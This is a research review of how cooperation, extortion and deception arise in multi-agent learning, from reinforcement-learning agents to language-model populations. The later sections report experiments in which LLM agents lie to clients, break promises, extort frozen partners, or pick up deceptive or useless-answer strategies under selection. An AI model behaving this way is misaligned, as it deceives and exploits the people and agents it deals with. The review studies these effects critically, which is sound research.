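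Bacteria that coordinate through chemical signals show a similar pattern. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports that their signalling system partly broke down when researchers lowered the relatedness of interacting cells.

### Letting agents choose their partners

In the robot experiments, the researchers decided who met whom. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let agents learn to choose their own partners. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and learned only from their own points, without copying one another. An agent got 4 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Before each round, every agent saw what the others had done in their last game and chose a partner, who could not refuse.

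With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they passed through four stages:

1. At first they chose partners badly and learned to defect.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to choose cooperators and defect against them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents played tit-for-tat, so defectors found fewer victims.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation.

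Partner choice therefore increased exploitation at first, because agents could use the same information to find good partners and easy victims. An experimenter who stopped after 4,000 episodes would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who stopped after 15,000.

Partner choice also helps cooperators in this game because a popular cooperator plays more games and never scores below 0 in any of them. In the donation game, a cooperator loses a point each time a non-donor chooses it, so being popular with exploiters would hurt it. Agents might then need to be able to refuse partners.

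Retaliation also made an agent less likely to be chosen as a partner, because an agent that defected to punish a defector looked like a defector itself in the next round. Unconditional cooperators avoided this problem and at one stage earned the most, but they relied on others to keep defectors in check. The result also depended on how often agents tried random actions. With more random actions, agents moved through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end. With too few, they never reached the cooperative stage, even in twice as many episodes.

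Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. Every agent learned whether to cooperate and which neighbours to play, and two neighbours played only if both agreed. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point, a defector got b points against a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0.

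At b = 1.20, 98.7% of agents ended up cooperating, but at b = 1.26 only 29.4% did. Early in training, cooperators played 77% of their possible games with other cooperators, while defectors played only 45% of theirs with other defectors. When b rose from 1.20 to 1.22, agents that remembered four rounds maintained cooperation, but among agents that used only the latest round, cooperation fell from 64% to 19%.

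Some of this cooperation may have come from the reward instead of partner choice. Ren and Zeng wanted to include social learning, so an agent's reward was not simply its own payoff. If s neighbours chose the same action as the agent and d chose the other action, its reward was

[(s + 1) × own payoff − d × average payoff of the other action] / 5.

Suppose b is 1.2 and cooperators across the grid average 3.5 points. An agent whose four neighbours all cooperate and play with it gets 4 points by cooperating and 4.8 by defecting. But its reward is 4 for cooperating and (4.8 − 14)/5 = −1.84 for defecting, so the formula removes the incentive to defect inside a group of cooperators. Ren and Zeng report that agents did worse when they learned only whether to cooperate, so partner choice did help. But because the reward formula also discourages defection, their experiment is weaker evidence than Anastassacos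 and colleagues' that partner choice alone can make selfish learners cooperate.

### What did the experiments change?

The main experiments changed different things, and their agents improved by different routes.

| Experiment | Who met whom | What was scored | How behaviour changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Random or similar agents | Own points or group total | Learning and copying |
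| Floreano and colleagues | Clones or unrelated robots | Own points or colony average | Copying and mutation |
| Mitri and colleagues | Five levels of relatedness | Own points | Copying and mutation |
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Random or chosen partners | Own points | Learning |
| Ren and Zeng | Neighbours who both agreed | Own payoff compared with others' | Learning |

Floreano and colleagues made the cleanest comparison because they tested every combination of the two changes in the same game. Wang and colleagues' results are more relevant to PBT, but their experiment didn't combine a shared reward network with assortative matchmaking, and changing the unit of selection also changed which agents shared a reward. None of these experiments combined gradient learning, copying and signals that agents could fake. The robots' withheld signals therefore suggest what selection on individual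 scores might do in PBT, but they don't show that it happens.

### Could selecting groups reward harm to outsiders?

Selecting on a group's success could favour groups that exploit outsiders, but these experiments could not show this because their groups never met. Each robot colony foraged alone. In Wang and colleagues' games, the total included every player, so agents with a shared reward network had no outsiders to exploit.

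Suppose instead that two groups of five play together. An agent can sacrifice 1 point to give each of its four teammates 2 points and make the other group lose 10. Its own group gains 7 points, but the ten players together lose 3. Selection on each group's total would favour this action, but selection on the total of all ten would discourage it.

A group might even benefit from harming other groups when doing so earns it no points. If a system compares groups with one another, Schaffer's condition applies to groups as it does to individuals, so such harm helps a group mainly when there are few groups.

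In Knight and colleagues' experiments, strategies evolved handshakes that limited cooperation to their own copies. This is some indirect evidence that cooperation within a group can occur alongside harm to others.

Harvest would allow a direct test in which two groups of five share one field and each group uses its own reward network. The experimenter would select the networks on either their own group's total or the total of both groups, and count how often agents tagged members of each group. The reward networks would also need an input that identifies teammates. Wang and colleagues' networks could not usefully treat particular players differently, because the other four were drawn at random for every game.

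## Does a mixed pool of opponents lead learners to extort or to cooperate?

A mixed pool of opponents can lead learners to extort some partners and cooperate with others. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, varied opponents teach an agent to adapt to whoever it is playing, which lets a learner extort it. When two adaptive agents are both still learning, their attempts to extort each other push them towards cooperation. If one is frozen, the other keeps extorting it.

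### Shaping an opponent's learning

An ordinary learner treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Let J(x, y) be its expected score when it uses policy x and its opponent uses policy y. Gradient learning changes x to raise J(x, y) as if y would stay the same, and two such learners usually end up defecting against each other. An agent that shapes its opponent also allows for what the opponent will learn from the game. It tries to raise

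J(x, y + Δy(x)),

where Δy(x) is the change that the opponent's next learning steps will make to its policy. Giving up points now can then pay, if it teaches the opponent to cooperate later.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested a version of this idea on two copies of a small language model. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five consecutive games, so its training could reflect how its play in one game affected the opponent in the next. The table shows average points per round after training.

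| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken (each wants the other to give way) | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies (a zero-sum guessing game) | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt (both do best if both take a risk) | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by always defecting, so this was worse than ordinary extortion. Extortion makes cooperation the opponent's best reply, whereas this shaper exploited an opponent that had learned a bad reply. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

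In the stag hunt, the same method left both players much better off. Whether shaping helps or harms the opponent therefore depends on what the shaper gains from it. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it earned most from mutual cooperation, every run ended in cooperation. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points, but in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperated while its opponent defected.

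In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that shapers trained against ordinary learners came to extort them. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative. A pool that contained only shapers from the start never escaped mutual defection, but a pool of shapers and ordinary learners reached cooperation.

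Meulemans and colleagues explain this by two opposing pressures. Against ordinary learners, a shaper earns more by drawing its opponent into cooperation, so it moves from defection towards extortion. Other shapers are harder to shape, so playing against them moves it from extortion towards cooperation. Without ordinary learners in the pool, shapers lack the pressure to leave defection.

Shapers that trained in the mixed pool cooperated with each other but still extorted ordinary learners, although they had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from how it played. In a two-player version of Cleanup, shapers that trained only against ordinary learners got them to do more of the cleaning, but the ordinary learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by rival methods. A player can therefore be better off being extorted than stuck in a worse conflict.

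### Cooperation without designated shapers

In these experiments, researchers decided in advance which agents would learn quickly and which would shape those learners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed that distinction in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. The Google team's agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other gains 2. Each player therefore gains 1 point a round if both cooperate and nothing if both defect.

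Each learner was a small sequence model, a neural network that chooses its next move from the whole history of the game. Such a model can change its behaviour during a game without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Learners played half their games against other learners and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Learners were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

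Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was a standard policy-gradient method called A2C. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a model to predict the moves and rewards in a game, including the agent's own moves. At each round, the agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds and chooses move a after history h with a probability proportional to

p(a | h) · exp(βQ(h, a)).

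Here p(a | h) is the predicted probability of the move, Q(h, a) is its estimated future reward, and β was 0.01. If a move's estimated reward is 10 points higher than the alternative's, its probability relative to the alternative rises by about 10%. The model then retrains on the resulting games, so these small changes accumulate.

With both methods, learners in the mixed pool came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why.

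| What the learner trained against | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Another learner and fixed strategies, unidentified | Cooperation between learners |
| Another learner and fixed strategies, identified in advance | Mutual defection |
| Another learner only | Mutual defection |
| Fixed strategies only | Adapts to each opponent within a game |
| A frozen copy of that adaptive agent | Extorts it |
| Another extortioner that is also learning | Moves towards cooperation |

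### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

An agent facing random fixed strategies has to adapt because the best reply differs between them. A simpler strategy, for example, might cooperate with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. Cooperating with it loses the agent 1 point but raises its expected gain in the next round by 2(p − q), so cooperation is worthwhile only if p − q is more than 1/2. With p and q drawn at random, that happens one time in eight. Otherwise, the best reply is to defect throughout. The calculation is harder for the strategies in the experiment, which also reacted to their own last move, but an agent still had to discover during the game whether cooperation was worthwhile. An agent that trained only against these strategies learned to find the best reply within a game.

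This ability made the agent vulnerable. Weis and colleagues froze it and trained a new learner against it. The new learner developed a strategy of cooperating less while still making cooperation the frozen agent's best reply. The frozen agent adapted during each game, but it could not learn across games that adapting was lowering its score.

An extortioner can earn at most 1.5 points a round in this game, because a partner that responds well can always avoid a loss by defecting. To earn that much, the extortioner would have to cooperate half the time with a partner that always cooperated and earned nothing on average. The A2C learner averaged about 1.25 points and the PPI learner about 0.9. The PPI learner therefore earned slightly less by extorting its partner than it would have from full mutual cooperation. The A2C learner's play was irregular, which Weis and colleagues take as a sign that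 it had found a complicated trick against that particular partner.

Next, they trained two of the extortioners against each other. Two fixed extortion strategies earn only the payoff for mutual defection when they play each other, but these agents could still adapt. Within a game, each responded to the other's extortion by cooperating more. Cooperation raised their scores, so the weight updates between games strengthened it. With PPI, the agents ended up cooperating. With A2C, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later fell back into mutual defection, apparently because training was unstable.

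In the full mixed pool, games against fixed strategies keep the agents adaptive, while games between learners simultaneously turn the resulting extortion into cooperation.

Telling agents whom they faced removed the need to adapt. Before the game, a learner received the five probabilities that defined its opponent's strategy if that strategy was fixed, or a marker if the opponent was another learner. It could then play one way against fixed strategies and another against learners, and the learners ended up defecting against each other. Cooperation therefore required both a varied pool and agents that had to work out their opponents' strategies during play.

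Removing the fixed strategies had the same effect. In the PPI version of this test, Weis and colleagues also changed the games used to pretrain the model, so the pool was not the only difference. But A2C had no pretraining and also ended in defection, which suggests that the pool itself mattered.

The main result held over ten runs of each method, but the experiments used only one two-player game and very small networks. Weis and colleagues also searched for the best-performing A2C settings, which may have favoured settings that led to cooperation, since mutual cooperation scores higher than mutual defection.

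### Partners that cannot learn or retaliate

The learners in the mixed pool cooperated with each other, but not with every opponent. Weis and colleagues examined games partway through training and found that an agent facing another learner began by trying to extort it, and both then cooperated more as the game went on. Once an agent had identified its opponent as a fixed strategy that did not reward cooperation the way tit-for-tat does, it mostly defected.

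Most members of a league are frozen. Agents can't extort cooperation in StarCraft, but a league like AlphaStar's could train agents for a social dilemma. A learner's gains from a frozen partner would then depend on how that partner behaved within a match.

| Frozen partner | Learner's best reply |
| --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | Defect |
| Adapts to get the most from each opponent | Extort it |
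| Plays tit-for-tat | Cooperate |
| Extorts | Cooperate on unequal terms |

A frozen partner can thus be safe from extortion if it retaliates within the match, but it can also extort a learner. Meulemans and colleagues took a policy that had learned to shape opponents over many of their learning steps, froze it, and trained a new ordinary learner against it. The new learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

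The mixed pool in the Google experiment is only a rough guide to a league that keeps frozen copies of its own adaptive agents. Half of the experiment's games were against fixed opponents, but these were simple random strategies. Such a league would offer many more partners to extort. Matchmaking might reduce the problem. If the league counted outscoring a partner as a win, prioritized fictitious self-play with its default weighting would seldom choose partners that the learner already extorted.

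An experimenter could test the effect of a mixed pool by varying the share of training games played against frozen adaptive agents from none to all. The trained agents would then play current learners, frozen agents and unconditional cooperators that they had not met in training. Adding a step that copies higher-scoring agents would show whether selection strengthens extortion. Neither Weis and colleagues nor Meulemans and colleagues tested this, since their agents changed only by learning.

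### How do trained agents treat strangers?

Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, measures how well agents cope with partners they did not train with. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained groups of agents on 21 games and then placed them among unfamiliar agents in over 80 test scenarios. The trained agents were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. They could not learn during the tests and were scored on their own average reward.

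Some groups trained on individual reward, while others, which Leibo and colleagues call prosocial, trained on the average score of all the players. Prosocial training often produced less robust agents. In the stag hunt, for instance, two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well among themselves as their selfish counterparts, but in the tests they scored closer to agents that moved at random. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

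The difference was larger in an open-field version of Harvest. The table shows the scores Leibo and colleagues report for two standard learning methods, A3C and V-MPO.

| Method and reward | Among themselves | First test with strangers | Second test with strangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A3C, individual | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C, prosocial | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| V-MPO, individual | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
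| V-MPO, prosocial | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

Among themselves, prosocial agents scored three to four times as much as selfish ones. They did at least as well as selfish agents in the first test but fell behind in the second. Prosocial training was clearly better in Cleanup, where only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. The strangers usually benefited from prosocial agents too, although the agents' score did not include that benefit.

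These results fit the Google experiment in one respect, since agents that never meet defectors have no reason to learn how to respond to them. But Leibo and colleagues tested only rewarding cooperation directly, which is a different remedy from training against varied opponents.

### What won the contests?

In a 2023 contest for the highest Melting Pot score, 23 teams reached the final stage and eight of them beat the best earlier method (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). The organisers ranked entries by the average reward of a team's own agents and did not count the rewards of the strangers they played with.

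High-scoring teams often left the strangers badly off. In one game, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then divided the territory between them. Selecting groups on their own total score could favour this kind of harm to outsiders.

The winning entry followed hand-written rules rather than learning. Its designers wrote a separate set for each of the four games, including a way to tell their own agents from strangers. Trivedi and colleagues found that hand-written entries were worse for strangers than learned ones, so the contest is better evidence about the scoring than about reinforcement learning.

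*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later used a statistical model to estimate the entries' social abilities from their results. The top entries tended to score well in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, while some lower-ranked entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation. A training system that copied the highest scorers would have discarded those lower-ranked entries.

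In the next contest, 25 teams each built an agent by writing a control program for the same language model, Gemma 2, to handle tasks such as haggling and organising a strike (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). Entries averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five clearly beat a simple baseline agent. The agents had particular trouble with tasks that required persuading others or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

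### Does partner variety always help?

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) found no clear benefit from varied partners among agents on the same team. In its simulation, observers spot moving targets and drones catch them. The standard method kept each agent with the same teammates throughout training, while the alternative chose each agent's policy at random for every episode from three that used different learning algorithms.

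LeRoy and Kolb then replaced one agent at a time with a policy trained by a different algorithm, DDQN. Teams trained with rotating partners averaged 174.5 points (standard deviation 180.3), and teams trained with the standard method averaged 129.4 (standard deviation 153.7). The difference was not statistically significant. Rotation also took three times as many training steps in total, because each agent had three policies to train.

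The scores vary so much that reliably detecting a difference of 45 points would take roughly 200 independent test games for each method, so this result does not rule out an effect of rotation. However, the test may have favoured rotation, because DDQN is a variant of DQN, one of the three algorithms in the rotating pool.

LeRoy and Kolb suggest that the standard method already provided some variety, since each agent's teammates kept changing as they learned. Their task also gave agents little reason to exploit one another. Varied opponents helped in the prisoner's dilemma by giving agents a reason to leave mutual defection, but these teams were not stuck in mutual defection.

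## What happens when language-model agents compete and the winners are copied?

When a system copies its most successful language-model agents, the population moves towards whatever the score rewards and picks up traits that merely accompany success. In one simulated market, a charge on long answers produced agents that were nearly always wrong. Copying spreads selfish strategies in some games and cooperative ones in others. There is less direct evidence that it spreads deception.

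The experiments differ in what they select. Some copy system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts a task. Others pass a successful agent's strategy to new agents, or let simulated users switch to the model and instructions of a better-paid user. None of these methods changes a model's weights, so selection can only bring out behaviour the model is already capable of. A few experiments train the model on its winning outputs, which is closer to population-based training.

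### A market that removes bankrupt agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put 20 agents in a market for arithmetic. All ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

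One version of the market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. Another did not fine errors but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) the agent produced. An agent went bankrupt and left the market when its balance fell below zero. The system then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" to create a replacement.

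Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about how the market worked or how well the agents had done, so no agent could have planned to exploit the payment rule.

An agent with accuracy a makes an average of 500a − 400 units per round in the first market, so it needs 80% accuracy to break even. In the second market, it has to use fewer than 100 tokens. The first agents were far from both targets, with 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens per answer.

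Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran ten controls without payments, in which the system removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents.

| | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Change | Final difference from control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | +57 points | +27 points |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | −27 points | −57 points |
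| Control | 38% | 67% | +29 points | – |

Accuracy rose even in the control, which had no selection. The rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for 12 comparisons, but with only ten runs they could not rule out a bias in the rewriting. A model asked to vary a short prompt may tend to add advice such as working step by step. If so, about half of the improvement in the first market came from rewriting, and the fall in the second market understates the effect of selection, because selection had to offset that tendency.

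Selection was especially severe when tokens cost money. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. Surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

### Traits that change together

Accuracy fell in the second market even though wrong answers were never rewarded. It was linked to answer length, because a model that writes out its working makes fewer mistakes. Biologists call traits correlated when selection on one also changes the other. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and almost as high in the control, at 0.78, so the link came from the model and not from the market.

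The agents never interacted, so they could not exploit one another. But they took payment for mostly useless answers, at the buyers' expense. Pilgrim and colleagues compare this to selfish behaviour, although no agent was pursuing its own interest.

Correlated traits make a scoring rule's effects harder to predict. If persuasive agents also tended to exaggerate, a system that copied the most persuasive ones would spread exaggeration even if exaggeration persuaded nobody. Traits may also be linked in unexpected ways. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a finding that training models to write insecure code made them behave badly in unrelated situations.

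This market is a demonstration with one model and one task, and its two versions differed in both fines and token charges. It removed agents that lost money, regardless of what other agents earned, so an agent could not survive by harming its rivals. That strategy sometimes works when a system ranks agents against each other.

### Did deception evolve in the bidding experiment?

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evolving Deception* that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy" when agents improve themselves under competition. Their experiment used 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, received only the bidders' statements. A second copy of GPT-4o received all the information and counted false claims.

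After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows results for agents whose instructions did not mention deception. The last two columns give the share of an agent's turns that contained deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before | Contracts won, after | Deceptive turns, before | Deceptive turns, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
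| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

Every model won more often and deceived more after rewriting its instructions, but this doesn't show that the extra deception won the contracts. DeepSeek had the largest increase in deception and the smallest increase in win rate. The agents had also seen their opponents' bids and could have learned other things from them, such as what clients wanted to hear.

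Nor does the experiment show that deception is evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Let E(S, T) be the payoff of strategy S against strategy T. In a large population, S is stable if, for every alternative T, either

E(S, S) > E(T, S),

or the two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T). Testing this would require a population of deceptive bidders with a few honest ones added, and a rule for copying those that did well. Ying and colleagues had each agent revise its own instructions once, after a single session. No agent replaced another, so there was no population under selection.

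Deception was also common before any revision, when between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model. Self-revision therefore increased an existing tendency.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to revise their instructions towards honesty and others towards deception. Gemini won every contract after honesty-guided revision, while Kimi won 90% after deception-guided revision. But about 40% of the honesty-guided agents' turns still contained deception, and Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session after honesty-guided revision, compared with fewer than four after unguided revision. These results show that guidance towards honesty need not make an agent lose contracts, but they provide little evidence about how a truthful bidder would do.

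A further test applied strategies learned in one scenario to nine others. Qwen won all nine with its deception-guided strategy and about six (67%) with its honesty-guided one. Ying and colleagues infer that deception transfers better between tasks, but a difference of three scenarios is weak evidence. The setup also favoured deception, because the client never checked a claim or found out later whether the winner could do the work.

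### How often do models deceive without any selection?

Copying winners can spread deception only if some agents already deceive or start to. *Four Bridges* (2026) found deception in every frontier model it tested, using a game where one player knows something the others don't. The models deceived the other players at rates from 6% to 100%, with an average of 73%. In six of the eight models, the rate fell when the uninformed players knew that someone in the group was informed but not who.

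How often language-model agents break their promises depends at least as much on the game as on the model. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of agents announced what they would do and then chose their moves. Across six games, each of three models ranged from almost never breaking its word to almost always doing so. When agents broke a promise, their private plans usually already described doing so.

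In one game, all five Llama agents regularly announced the expensive option and then chose the cheap one. Each earned more than it would have at the game's equilibrium. Copying the highest scorers could therefore preserve false announcements even when they leave no one worse off. How often agents deceive is weak evidence of how much they gain from it. In the Among Us experiment, too, deceptive statements did not reliably predict who won.

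### Strategies handed down to new agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment on selection among language-model agents, in which populations of 12 agents played a version of the donation game. In each round, a donor gave up part of its resources and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, but donors could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round and how the recipient's earlier partners had behaved.

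After 12 rounds, the half of the population with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores, then wrote their own strategies. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and GPT-4o became less generous. Even Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. Its first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. This suggests that cooperation may need a minimum level of initial generosity to start, though five runs are too few to be sure.

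Vallinder and Hughes could not tell how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Those tendencies could make the populations diverge even if survivors were chosen at random. A control with random survivors, like the one in the arithmetic market, would separate this effect from selection.

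There was also some sign of selection. In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors were increasingly more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. In later generations, Claude agents gave less to recipients who had given little to others, so generous agents received more from later donors.

In a second version, donors could also spend resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters, and their average resources fell sharply. Claude agents did it in fewer than 0.1% of encounters and ended up richer than before. Under Schaffer's condition, spending 1 unit to destroy 2 does not improve an agent's position relative to the average of 11 others, so it helps the agent only if it changes how agents behave.

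Newer models also often favour cooperation in two-player games. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models from 2025 and 2026 to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Populations of 12 players then evolved by the Moran process, which copies players with higher payoffs more often. Each type of strategy started with four players, so if payoffs made no difference, each would take over the population in one third of runs.

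Each model wrote strategies under three styles of prompt, giving 12 combinations. Cooperative players took over most often in ten of them, and neutral players in the other two. But when aggressive players started with eight of the 12 places and one move in ten went wrong at random, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs. They exceeded the 67% expected by chance in only three combinations.

Prompting a model to criticise and improve its own strategies narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative players' payoffs in all four models, compared with unrevised strategies. A general improvement in strategic skill can therefore make aggression more competitive even when no one asks for that.

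### Users who imitate successful users

Cooperation did much worse in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who each used an AI agent to play for them. Each user chose one of three models and told it to be either collective or selfish. The simulation then gave the user one of the hundreds of strategies the model had already written for that instruction.

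After several games, each user compared payoffs with a random other user and sometimes switched to that person's model and instruction. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the probability that user i copied user j was

1 / (1 + exp(π_i − π_j)),

where π is a user's payoff. A user copied an equally successful person half of the time and someone who had done better by 0.2 about 55% of the time. Selection was therefore gentle, but it ran for 2,000 generations. Users also occasionally changed model or instruction at random.

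Willis and colleagues used three games. In the public goods game, the group doubles whatever its members contribute and divides it equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. In the common resource game, players who harvest too much can destroy the supply. The table shows averages from the end of 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the group could get and 100% at the highest.

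| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some of them, by chance, consist entirely of collective users, and these groups do very well. If half of all users are collective, an average of one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, but practically no groups of 64 will be.

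This is probably not the whole explanation. Random grouping gives collective users no more collective partners than it gives selfish ones, so an agent that always contributes would still earn less than one that never does. Playing more games in each generation, which averages out lucky groupings, made little difference.

Two other features of small groups may matter more. In the public goods game, someone who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so a contributor's net loss is nearly twice as large in the larger group. Many strategies also contribute only if enough others did so in the previous round, so a single player can lead the rest of a group of four to cooperate or defect but has little influence in a group of 64.

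The same model could look cooperative in one study and selfish in the other. In Zúñiga Bolívar's pairs, GPT-5.4 Mini's unrevised aggressive strategies took over only 2% of the time when each type started with equal numbers. In the other study's groups of 64, the model's selfish version ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. Groups made up mostly of its selfish strategies earned close to the lowest possible total in the public goods game. The selfish version still spread, because users copied people who had done slightly better than themselves, even though its spread made everyone poorer.

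The simulation leaves out reputation, communication and the trouble of switching products, any of which might slow this decline. The results also depended on how strongly users favoured better-paid people, though large groups did worse throughout. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar pattern with rule-breaking, which spread quickly among agents once some had done it successfully.

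### What if agents can make promises?

Communication can help either honest agents or deceptive ones, depending on whether players can withhold cooperation from someone who lies. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave each copy of the model Gemma 3 one of three instructions. Neutral agents were told only to earn points, benevolent agents not to deceive or take advantage of anyone, and deceptive agents to mislead others for their own gain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate.

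The researchers measured what each type earned against every other and calculated how a large population would change if the higher earners spread. With messages allowed, benevolent agents earned more than deceptive ones against every kind of partner. In the calculations, the population usually became entirely benevolent, and deceptive agents died out. When they allowed for uncertainty in the payoffs, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the calculations. Without messages, an all-deceptive population was stable in 26%.

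In the second game, which resembled Cleanup, four agents could either harvest apples or remove waste. The table shows average points per round when one deceptive agent joined three others.

| Other three agents | Messages | Deceptive agent | Each of the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

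Messages widened the deceptive agent's lead by making the others clean more. It had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. A partner in the prisoner's dilemma can respond to a liar by defecting, but agents who stop cleaning in the waste game punish everyone, including one another.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues calculated long-run selection only for the prisoner's dilemma. In the waste game, the payoffs suggest that copying high scorers would spread deceptive agents, at least while they are rare. Because the researchers instructed agents to deceive, their results show when deception would be advantageous but not whether it would arise without instruction.

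### Training a model on its winning messages

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. For each product, election candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, commented on both messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the message that most of the simulated people chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

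Another model, GPT-4o, checked the results for false or harmful content. The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The table uses only results from text feedback, so its figures can be compared. The win rate is measured against the same model before training, so 50% means no improvement.

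| Task and model | Win rate after training | False content before | False content after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

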